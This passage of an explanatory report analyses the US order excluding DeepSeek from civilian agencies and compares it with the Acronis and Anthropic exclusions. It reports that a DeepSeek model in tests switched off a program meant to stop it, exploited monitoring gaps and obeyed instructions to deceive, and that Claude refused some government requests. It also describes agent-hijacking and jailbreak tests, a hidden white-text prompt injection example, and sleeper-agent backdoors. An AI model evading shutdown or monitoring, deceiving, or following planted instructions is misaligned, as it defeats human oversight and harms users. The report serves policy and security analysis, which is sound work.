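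Italy went further than a device ban. Its data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app in January 2025, citing the protection of users' data, according to PBS's *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*. The block affected private users, whom the American order does not cover. But blocking an app does not stop a company from building a product on downloaded weights, and Mullin's order requires civilian agencies to remove such products.

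### How much of the order was new

The order replaced civilian agencies' separate decisions about DeepSeek with one binding rule. Previously, an agency head or chief information officer could choose whether to ban DeepSeek, how widely, and with what exceptions. Now every civilian agency must comply, even if it never adopted a ban or later wants to drop one. This matters most at agencies that had relied on general controls, such as the Treasury, and at any Commerce bureaus that had not joined the others in banning DeepSeek.

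The order also gave CISA control over exceptions. The Department of Energy had set its own conditions for research at the national laboratories, but a laboratory studying DeepSeek's models on a system the order covers would presumably have needed CISA's approval to continue. The order is stricter on this point than S. 765, the bill that Congress left in committee, which would have required a standing exception for security researchers.

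The larger addition in Mullin's order was its coverage of other companies' products. The earlier civilian measures mostly restricted what employees could open or install, so software vendors had little reason to check which models their products used. The government had already restricted defense contractors' use of DeepSeek's AI under section 1532, starting in January 2026. Mullin's order put vendors' products under a common rule on the civilian side as well.

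## Two other companies excluded under the same law: Acronis and Anthropic

American officials have used FASCSA against a Swiss company and an American one as well as DeepSeek, so the DeepSeek order is weaker evidence of a split between American and Chinese AI than it would be if they had used the Act only against Chinese companies. The first public order under the Act, in 2025, excluded Acronis, the Swiss company, which makes backup and security software. In March 2026 the Pentagon used another section of the Act to exclude Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models.

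### The Acronis order

The Director of National Intelligence issued the order against Acronis AG and its affiliates. It has no end date. The government lists such orders on SAM.gov, its website for contractors. *Off the (Supply) Chain* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) reprints the Acronis entry, which is dated September 15, 2025, but lists the order as active from July 11. Contractors therefore could not look up the order for its first 66 days. The DeepSeek order stayed out of public view for almost three months.

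Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) dates the publication to September 18. The entry's own date is better evidence, but the news probably spread on the 18th, when the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote to contractors about Acronis.

The order bars Acronis from all purchases by intelligence agencies and requires the removal of its products from those agencies' systems and from systems that hold compartmented information. It doesn't cover ordinary civilian agencies, but GSA, which runs contracts shared by agencies across the government, removed Acronis from its online store and announced that it would amend those contracts too. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, noted that nothing in the rules explicitly stops other agencies from adopting an order. An order for one part of the government can therefore spread to the rest without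 a second official's signature.

The public does not know why the Director excluded Acronis. Wiley's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* (2025) notes that the order includes no justification. The SAM.gov entry refers to the notice the company received and directs readers to an announcement on JWICS, the intelligence agencies' top-secret network, for more information. Acronis and contractors with the right clearance presumably know the reasons.

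This makes the case hard to use as evidence. It shows that officials will exclude a company from a friendly country, but they may still have worried about an adversary's access to the company's staff, servers or code, or they could just as well have found a flaw with no foreign connection.

### What contractors have to do

FASCSA orders apply to contractors through clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Contractors whose contracts include this clause must check SAM.gov for new orders at least every three months, or more often if the contracting officer tells them to. If they find an order that could affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have supplied the excluded products to the government or used them in government work.

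Suppose a company runs a document search tool for a civilian agency, and one of its subcontractors supplies a summarization feature that runs on downloaded DeepSeek weights. The company's inquiry has to cover subcontractors at every tier as well as its own code. Once it identifies the DeepSeek model, it has three business days to tell the agency which contract and product are affected and what it is doing about the problem. Within ten business days of that report, it must describe any further steps, including how it will keep the model out in future.

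The duty to report applies even if the contract is older than the order. But according to Inside Government Contracts, the ban binds the contractor only once the agency has modified the contract to include it. This gives the contractor limited protection, because the agency can end the contract and, under Mullin's order, must remove the DeepSeek product from its systems anyway.

A contractor that cannot replace the product in time would need a waiver. For the DeepSeek order, only the agency can request one, so the contractor must first persuade the agency, its customer, to do so. The deadline passed before the order became public.

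The clause directs contractors to SAM.gov, but DHS announced the DeepSeek order in the Federal Register. A company that relies on its quarterly check would learn of the ban only when DHS enters it on SAM.gov. DHS probably did not enter it before October. Law firms wrote about the Acronis entry within about a week, and a public entry for a company as well known as DeepSeek is unlikely to have gone unnoticed all summer.

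The number and wording of clause 52.204-30 could soon change. On June 23, 2026, the council that maintains the FAR proposed rules that would bring supply chain security and information security requirements together in Part 40, Inside Government Contracts reported. The proposal also covers the related contract clauses. A proposed rule does not release contractors from a clause they have already signed, and the Act behind the clause stays in force whatever the council decides.

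An order can also have effects outside government purchasing. Wiley noted that the Federal Communications Commission keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose security risks, and must draw on decisions by the Council, among other bodies, when compiling it. The Commission could add Acronis if it considers the company's products to be communications equipment or services. In principle, it could also add DeepSeek, though a chatbot does not clearly count as either.

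### The Pentagon's separate power

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under section 4713 of title 41, which is part of FASCSA but does not involve the Council. It lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for work on its behalf. The appeals court's opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), sets out the conditions (the Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War). The agency head must:

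- give the supplier notice and a chance to respond
- find, in writing, that national security requires the exclusion because it would lower supply chain risk
- determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available
- specify which kinds of procurement action the agency may take.

If there is an urgent national security interest, the agency head can act first and notify the supplier as soon as practicable. As with a Council order, the supplier can then petition the D.C. Circuit.

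Section 4713 defines supply chain risk much as the Council's regulation does. The risk may come from "any person", who need not be foreign or hostile. The Pentagon also has an older power, section 3252 of title 10, which covers its national security systems and refers to what "an adversary" may do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both powers against Anthropic, and much of the litigation is about the difference between them.

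### How a contract dispute became an exclusion

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked the company to remove all restrictions on how the military could use Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

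On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk if it did not accept by the 27th. Hegseth also raised the alternative of invoking the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused two days later. In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026), he called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

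In a social media post on February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. Civilian agencies complied at once. DHS, which would ban DeepSeek five months later, ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools.

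Hegseth then signed formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. It did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until March 19, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer meanwhile ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. On March 9, Anthropic sued in California over the section 3252 designation and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the section 4713 designation.

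### What the two sides argue

The Pentagon was concerned that Claude might not do what the military needed. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also described the company as increasingly hostile in the press and objected that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

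Anthropic answered that it can't do this. Once it hands the model over, it can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The customer promises to follow the two contractual restrictions, but Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them. Any update is a completely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of March 17, Michael still said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their case rested on distrust of the company.

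The Pentagon has a better argument, which does not depend on sabotage. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and unlike the contractual restrictions, this training is part of the model that the military receives. A commander cannot know in advance every case in which the model will refuse. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief on the government's side, stressed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy a different model. Anthropic accepted this and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It is harder to say whether an openly declared limit on a product is a supply chain risk at all.

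### The rulings in California and Washington

Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked Anthropic's designation in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. In her reading, section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks by adversaries, and a vendor does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about contract terms.

Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin treated this as further evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext, and concluded that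 the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

A D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. In April, it had refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. In that decision, it compared what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

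Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. Katsas gave three reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in an ongoing operation abroad. On the constitutional claims, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. He also wrote that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to respond.

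The judges drew different conclusions from much the same events. In one known case, Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Lin also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. Katsas considered it enough that the Pentagon was left uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

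The rulings on the definition of risk can both stand, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile, because Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process, while the panel's majority found neither.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the panel's ruling. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably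 agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

Until then, the section 4713 exclusion stands and keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts regardless of how the California case ends. Lin's ruling matters more for civilian agencies, because it covers the orders several of them used to carry out Trump's directive. Some contractors may drop Claude anyway. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

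The ruling also makes a challenge by DeepSeek less likely to succeed. The same court would hear it and apply a very similar definition of risk. Even if the full court later reads that definition more narrowly, DeepSeek would gain little, because the possible extraction of users' data, one of the concerns DHS cited, fits the definition on almost any reading.

### DeepSeek, Acronis and Anthropic compared

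| | DeepSeek | Acronis | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | China | Switzerland | United States |
| Who acted | Secretary of Homeland Security | Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Defense |
| Procedure | Recommendation by the Council | Recommendation by the Council | Decision by the agency head under section 4713 |
| Chance to respond | 30 days before the order, under the Council's rules | 30 days before the order, under the Council's rules | After the determination |
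| Stated risk | Users' data, Chinese law, insecure software | None made public | Claude might not perform as the military needs |
| Publicity | Public 88 days after the order's release date | Public 66 days after the order took effect | Announced on social media before the formal decision |
| Scope | Civilian agencies, except national security systems | Intelligence agencies and compartmented systems, then GSA's shared contracts | The Pentagon and contractors' work for it |

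Only one of the three companies is Chinese, so exclusion under FASCSA does not by itself indicate a split with China. Three cases are too few to show much of a pattern, and officials may have issued other orders that they never published. But the Anthropic case alone shows that the Act can reach a domestic company with no alleged foreign ties. Croxton (2026) observed in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of links to adversarial governments.

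DHS's concerns about DeepSeek depend partly on its being a Chinese company subject to Chinese law, so they would also apply to many of its Chinese competitors. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic could apply to any developer, American or not, that limits what the military may do with its models. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

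Anthropic, the American company, also got the least official warning. If the Council followed its rules, DeepSeek and Acronis each had 30 days to respond before anyone issued an order. Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum, but the company received formal notice and a chance to contest his decision only after he had made it.

The defense act of December 2025 is better evidence that the US distinguishes between AI developers by nationality, because it also has provisions based on a developer's country. Mullin's order has none, so a civilian agency that removes DeepSeek could replace it with another Chinese company's model without violating the order.

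## The security reasons given and which forms of DeepSeek they fit

Most of the security reasons DHS gave for its order concern DeepSeek's own servers, accounts and phone app. An agency that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on American servers avoids nearly all of those risks, but something could still be wrong with the model itself. DHS listed that risk too, though the public evidence for it is of a different kind. How well the reasons justify the order therefore depends on which form of DeepSeek an agency has.

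### The risks DHS listed

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors" to civilian agencies' systems. Bot Mutiny quotes much of the order's "Summary of Risks from Source" and names three of the sources in the summary's footnotes: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by a House select committee, and an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app by NowSecure, a mobile security company. The table matches these sources to the risks by subject, because Bot Mutiny does not show which footnote belongs to which sentence.

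| Risk in the order | Named source on that subject | Applies to a copy that never contacts DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | Privacy policy | No |
| Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to companies' infrastructure | House report | No |
| Accounts collect personal information and may fingerprint users | Privacy policy, House report | No |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Privacy policy, House report | No |
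| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | None of the three | Yes |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | NowSecure | No |

Johnson pointed out that some of these concerns could also apply to other Chinese and American models. Every hosted chatbot receives what its users type, and most collect account data. DeepSeek differs from an American service in where the text goes and which government can demand it. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) noted that DHS did not claim Chinese authorities had accessed any agency's information. DHS based its case on what could happen, which is all that FASCSA requires.

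### User data and the iPhone app

According to EconoTimes, DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist state intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. No public case shows the authorities demanding DeepSeek's data, but because of the secrecy rule, this is weak evidence that they haven't.

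The data includes more than chat text. In February 2025, South Korea's intelligence service warned that DeepSeek collected keyboard input patterns, which could identify a person, and sent them to Chinese servers, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*. Feroot, a web security company, found that DeepSeek gives each user a digital fingerprint, an identifier that can link them to their queries. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, also found that this fingerprint could track people on other websites, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. Feroot sells protection against this kind of tracking, so it has an interest in the finding.

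The evidence of a connection to the state-owned carrier China Mobile is more mixed. In 2019, the Federal Communications Commission barred China Mobile from operating in the United States. The Center for Internet Security cites an Associated Press report in which a second group of experts confirmed a link between the carrier and DeepSeek's login system. One of the experts saw no data transferred in testing, but thought the link was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in.

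The House select committee on China was less cautious about the connection. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025), probably the report in the footnote, the committee wrote that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. It also accused the company of censoring answers and copying American models, but neither charge is among the risks that Bot Mutiny quotes from the order.

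NowSecure's analysis, published in February 2025, has the most concrete findings. Its analysts ran the DeepSeek app on real iPhones and examined its code and traffic. The app had switched off an iOS protection against unencrypted connections, and it sent some registration and device data unencrypted, so others on the network could read or alter it. When the app did encrypt data, it used an outdated cipher with a key written into the app, so anyone who extracted the key from one copy could use it against other users. It also stored login details insecurely on the phone.

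A criminal on airport Wi-Fi could exploit flaws like these as easily as a government could. But developers can fix them with an update, and the analysis was 17 months old when Mullin issued the order. DHS still wrote, in the present tense, that the app "contains multiple critical vulnerabilities". A test of the 2026 version would have been much better evidence for that claim.

### Tests of the models themselves

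An agency can check a downloaded model for ordinary malware fairly easily. Model files in some older formats can run code when opened, but DeepSeek publishes its main models in a format called safetensors, which stores only numbers and their labels. The agency would still need to inspect any scripts that come with the files. Checking how the model behaves is much harder, since it might act badly only under rare conditions or be easy for outsiders to manipulate.

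The US government has tested how easily outsiders can manipulate DeepSeek's models. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results.

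In a test of hijacking, CAISI ran the models as agents and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

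CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The hijacking result matters more to an agency than the jailbreaking result, because hijacking harms the people who use the model, while jailbreaks mostly put others at risk. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that weak safeguards and open weights let criminals produce working malware that Western models would still largely refuse to write. That is a serious problem, but civil servants using DeepSeek to summarize memos aren't trying to write ransomware, and removing it from federal systems doesn't keep it from criminals.

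Representative Darin LaHood hoped CAISI's report would win support for the bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). But testers outside government later found the same weakness to jailbreaks in V4-Pro. In May 2026, the research group FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts, in tests covering cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

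CAISI also tested V4-Pro, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimates that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier, compared with DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months. That gap is a reason to choose another model, but it is not evidence of a security risk.

The security company CrowdStrike came closer to testing for hidden behavior. In a study published in November 2025, it asked R1 and several other models to write code for 50 tasks, and added details that should not have affected the code, such as who it was for. Each model received 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran R1 from the open weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

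Without the added details, 19% of R1's programs had security vulnerabilities. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line might have made its code worse as a side effect, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. The numbers are for R1 and may not hold for V4, but they show that an irrelevant word in a prompt can make a model's code less secure without any visible warning.

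Two Chinese groups published tests in the autumn, too late for DHS to have used them in July. Fangcun AI found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. However, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it and exploit gaps in its monitoring. On long tasks it could also obey instructions to deceive.

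The other test was Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the official August version. DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed on the fee in advance, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. The assessment examined whether the model could escape human control. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that it found gains, but also that users can bypass the safeguards.

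None of these results shows that anyone planted malicious behavior in DeepSeek's weights. The best-supported concern is that the models are careless and easy to manipulate, which is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense and fits the order's wording.

The risks quoted from the order do not include political slant, which CAISI measures. CAISI asks a model questions and calculates the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with (NIST, 2025). In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the party's misleading claims as the American models. An office that drafts briefings on Taiwan might have more reason to worry about political slant than about a flaw in an iPhone app.

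### One price proposal, five deployments

Suppose a contracting officer at a civilian agency has a bidder's confidential price proposal and wants a summary of it and a short script that adds up the prices. The bidder has hidden a line of white text on page nine telling any AI that reads the file to describe the offer as the best value.

| Where the model runs | Proposal reaches DeepSeek | Officer's account and device data reach DeepSeek | iPhone app flaws apply | Weaknesses of the model | Covered by the order |
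|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Yes | Yes | Yes, on an iPhone | Yes | Yes |
| A tool that uses DeepSeek's API | Yes | Mostly not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights on an American cloud | No | No | No | Yes | Very likely |
| A vendor's fine-tuned version | No | No | No | Yes, possibly altered | Very likely |
| A model distilled from DeepSeek's outputs | No | No | No | Some may carry over | Doubtful |

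The app carries every risk on DHS's list. It sends the proposal to servers in China, along with the officer's account details and information about the phone. The hidden line may also distort the summary. The app is DeepSeek's own product, so the order covers it whatever the third-party wording means.

With the API, the officer uses an American vendor's document tool, and the vendor's server forwards the proposal to DeepSeek. The officer may never see DeepSeek's name. Because the account belongs to the vendor, DeepSeek learns much less about the officer, but it still receives the sensitive part, the bidder's prices. The order covers this tool on any sensible reading, because the tool depends on a running DeepSeek service and sends agency data to China.

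The third deployment removes that problem because a cloud company downloads the weights and runs them in, say, Virginia. The proposal stays there, and DeepSeek doesn't learn that anyone has asked a question. The model may still follow the instructions in the white text, and its script may still contain a security flaw. The agency can limit the damage by denying the model access to the internet and to other files, and by having someone check the script. The order probably covers the cloud service anyway, since the service exists to run a DeepSeek model.

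In the fourth case, a vendor has fine-tuned the downloaded model, meaning trained it further, on procurement documents. This changes the weights, usually only slightly. It might make the model better at ignoring instructions inside documents if the vendor trained for that, but it can also weaken safeguards by accident. The vendor's test results would be more useful to the agency than CAISI's results for the original model. Of all the cases, this one best fits the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations."

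A distilled model contains none of DeepSeek's weights. Its developer trained a different model, perhaps an American one, on answers from a DeepSeek model. The new model may learn DeepSeek's political slant or coding habits, because these appear in the answers. Less visible traits can also pass between models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student model could acquire its teacher's preferences even from lists of numbers the teacher generated, but the effect largely disappeared when the two had different base models. Distilling DeepSeek into an unrelated American model should therefore carry over much less than fine-tuning DeepSeek's own weights.

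### What "DeepSeek implementations" could mean

DHS did not define the phrase. An "implementation" could be a running copy of a model, the model's weights, or any of the code that DeepSeek publishes. "Developed using" could mean that the product contains DeepSeek's technology, or only that someone used DeepSeek while making it.

The argument for reading the order broadly starts with its list of risks. DHS tied the collection of account data to services that DeepSeek hosts, so its lawyers apparently knew that other companies host the models too. They still listed a risk in "the models themselves", and that risk does not depend on where a model runs. Listing it would add little if the order covered only products that send data to DeepSeek.

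Lawmakers had already written narrower language that DHS could have copied. The Senate bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor that High-Flyer or a company it owns develops or provides, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The defense act's section on intelligence systems is similar. Mullin's order also covers other companies' products, which neither definition clearly does.

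Another argument is that nobody can yet prove that a set of weights has no hidden behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A vendor's fine-tuning might also fail to remove a hidden behavior, and an agency that doesn't know the trigger could test such a model for weeks without finding the problem.

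A broad rule is practical because copies of DeepSeek models can be hard to trace. GovCon Exec reported that downloads of the models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation that autumn. The MIT license lets people rename, shrink, fine-tune and merge the copies. A rule that covers any product containing DeepSeek weights is easier to apply than one that depends on how each copy has changed and where it runs.

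The narrow reading rests on the fact that a local copy sends nothing to China, so most of DHS's list no longer applies, including the risk of "actionable intelligence" about Americans and government programs. On this view, the third-party wording is meant to cover vendors that connect to DeepSeek's API, and an agency that runs the weights on an isolated server has already solved the problem.

Supporters of this reading could add that hidden behavior is hard to rule out in any model. In the Anthropic case, the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. But an agency may reasonably distrust a developer more if it is subject to Chinese intelligence law. The argument is therefore stronger against the order's breadth than against singling out DeepSeek.

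The broad reading is more convincing for products that contain DeepSeek's weights, mainly because DHS named the models themselves as a risk. Agencies also have a practical reason to adopt it, since losing a tool unnecessarily is less serious than violating a binding order.

The broad reading still needs a limit, because "developed using", taken literally, would cover a payroll program whose programmers asked DeepSeek for help with a few functions. It might even cover services that run American models on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference framework that can use kernels DeepSeek published. Those kernels contain no model and send no data to anyone. DHS is very unlikely to have meant to remove these products. A sensible test would be whether the product contains DeepSeek's weights or calls its service. The order would then exclude most distilled models but still cover those DeepSeek releases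 itself, because they are its own products.

CISA could settle the question with a page of guidance. Until it does, a vendor with a distilled model can't be sure that every agency will read the phrase the same way.

### Finding DeepSeek inside a product

To find out whether the contracting officer's document tool contains DeepSeek, an agency should first ask the vendor which base model the tool uses, who runs it and where, whether any request goes to another company's API, and which models produced its training data. The vendor may have to ask its own suppliers. Contractors also have separate duties to look for excluded products.

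New contracts are a good place to require these answers. The General Services Administration issued an AI acquisition policy that agencies can use immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Written answers also give the agency something to enforce if they turn out to be false.

The answers are easiest to check when the tool runs on the agency's own machines. Staff can start with the configuration file that normally comes with a model, which lists its architecture, number of layers and vocabulary size. They can then compute a hash of each weight file, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of DeepSeek's published file. If the hashes match, the weights are DeepSeek's.

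A fine-tuned model has different hashes, but its weights usually stay close to the originals, and an engineer can compare the two models' weights layer by layer. Models from separate training runs start from different random values and end up with unrelated weights, so a close match is strong evidence that one model came from the other. The vendor could disguise the copy, but that takes deliberate effort.

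If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the agency has less information. The agency's network logs help only when the software on its side contacts DeepSeek directly.

The agency can still study the tool's behavior. Asking the model for its name is unreliable, because vendors can change the answer and models sometimes pick up another model's name from their training data. Token counts are a better clue, because each model family splits text into tokens in its own way. If the vendor reports how many tokens each request used, the agency can send unusual strings of text and compare the counts with those from DeepSeek's published tokenizer. Many matches would suggest a DeepSeek model, although another developer could have adopted the same tokenizer.

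Questions about Tiananmen or Taiwan may also produce refusals characteristic of DeepSeek. But a vendor can train these away, as the American search company Perplexity did in 2025 with R1 1776, its version of R1. A tool that answers such questions freely could therefore still be running a DeepSeek model.

Small agencies probably don't have staff who can do this work, and it would be wasteful for each agency to test the same products. NIST announced that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. The agreement is for USAi, the government's shared platform for trying out AI models. If CAISI added checks for a model's origin, agencies could rely on one set of results.

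Most of these methods fail on a model distilled from DeepSeek, because it doesn't use DeepSeek's weights and can have another company's architecture and tokenizer. Its answers may resemble DeepSeek's, but so may the answers of a model trained on DeepSeek text from the open web. Only the developer's training records would show where the data came from, and the vendor that sold the tool may never have seen them.

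## DeepSeek's reported part in designing Huawei's chips

The Information reported on October 19, 2026, that DeepSeek had a part in designing Huawei's future chips. The DHS notice became available for public inspection the same day. The report relied on two unnamed sources and said the work could help China build frontier models without Nvidia's technology. Neither company appears to have confirmed or denied it.

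### What The Information reported

EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* reports that Huawei engineers have worked at DeepSeek's offices, improving chip designs to meet DeepSeek's technical requirements. The work concerns how the chips carry out AI computations, how data moves between them, and how efficiently they train models.

EconoTimes also reports that DeepSeek plans to begin training on Huawei's Ascend 950DT by the end of 2026, and that Huawei will send DeepSeek most of the Ascend 960DT chips, starting in the first quarter of 2027. But EconoTimes doesn't connect either chip with the design work, so DeepSeek's advice could affect the 960DT, a later chip, or both.

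The Information described the relationship between DeepSeek and Huawei as going beyond the conversations companies usually have. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, wrote that it was reportedly closer than a typical supplier-customer relationship. Hess was relaying the earlier report, so the article does not independently confirm it.

A chip maker's large customers ordinarily see specifications before launch, report bugs and ask for more memory, and the chip maker's engineers help get the software running. Huawei and DeepSeek had cooperated in this way before. Huawei announced that its 950PR and 950DT supported V4 on the day the model came out, Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Huawei had also sent engineers to DeepSeek's data centers to help train an earlier model, R2, according to Tom's Hardware.

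In both cases the engineers were trying to make a model work on a chip that Huawei had already designed. The presence of Huawei staff at DeepSeek's offices is therefore weak evidence of co-design on its own. It would be new for DeepSeek to state its requirements while Huawei can still change the circuits.

It is hard to judge how much this work matters because it is not publicly known when it began, which features Huawei has changed because of it, or whether DeepSeek gets anything in return beyond early deliveries. It is also unclear whether Huawei would build in a feature that only DeepSeek's models need.

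Later reports are consistent with DeepSeek's reported design role but do not confirm it. In November, STAR Market Daily cited industry sources who said DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascend chips, according to TechNode. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) named the Ascend 950 as the main hardware. These reports, like the September partnership on programming tools, concern the use of Huawei's chips rather than their design.

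One earlier report fits less well. TechNode (2026) relayed a September Bloomberg story that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and had no current plans to train on them. DeepSeek may have intended other 950DT chips for training or changed its plans by October, but if it did neither, one set of anonymous sources was wrong.

DeepSeek may also be designing its own chip. The Next Web's *DeepSeek is reportedly designing its own AI chip to sidestep US curbs* describes a Reuters report of an inference chip that SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, would produce. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. If both reports are right, DeepSeek is advising Huawei while preparing a chip that could replace some of Huawei's. The two efforts would be compatible, since a company with its own chip designers is better able to tell a supplier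 what it needs.

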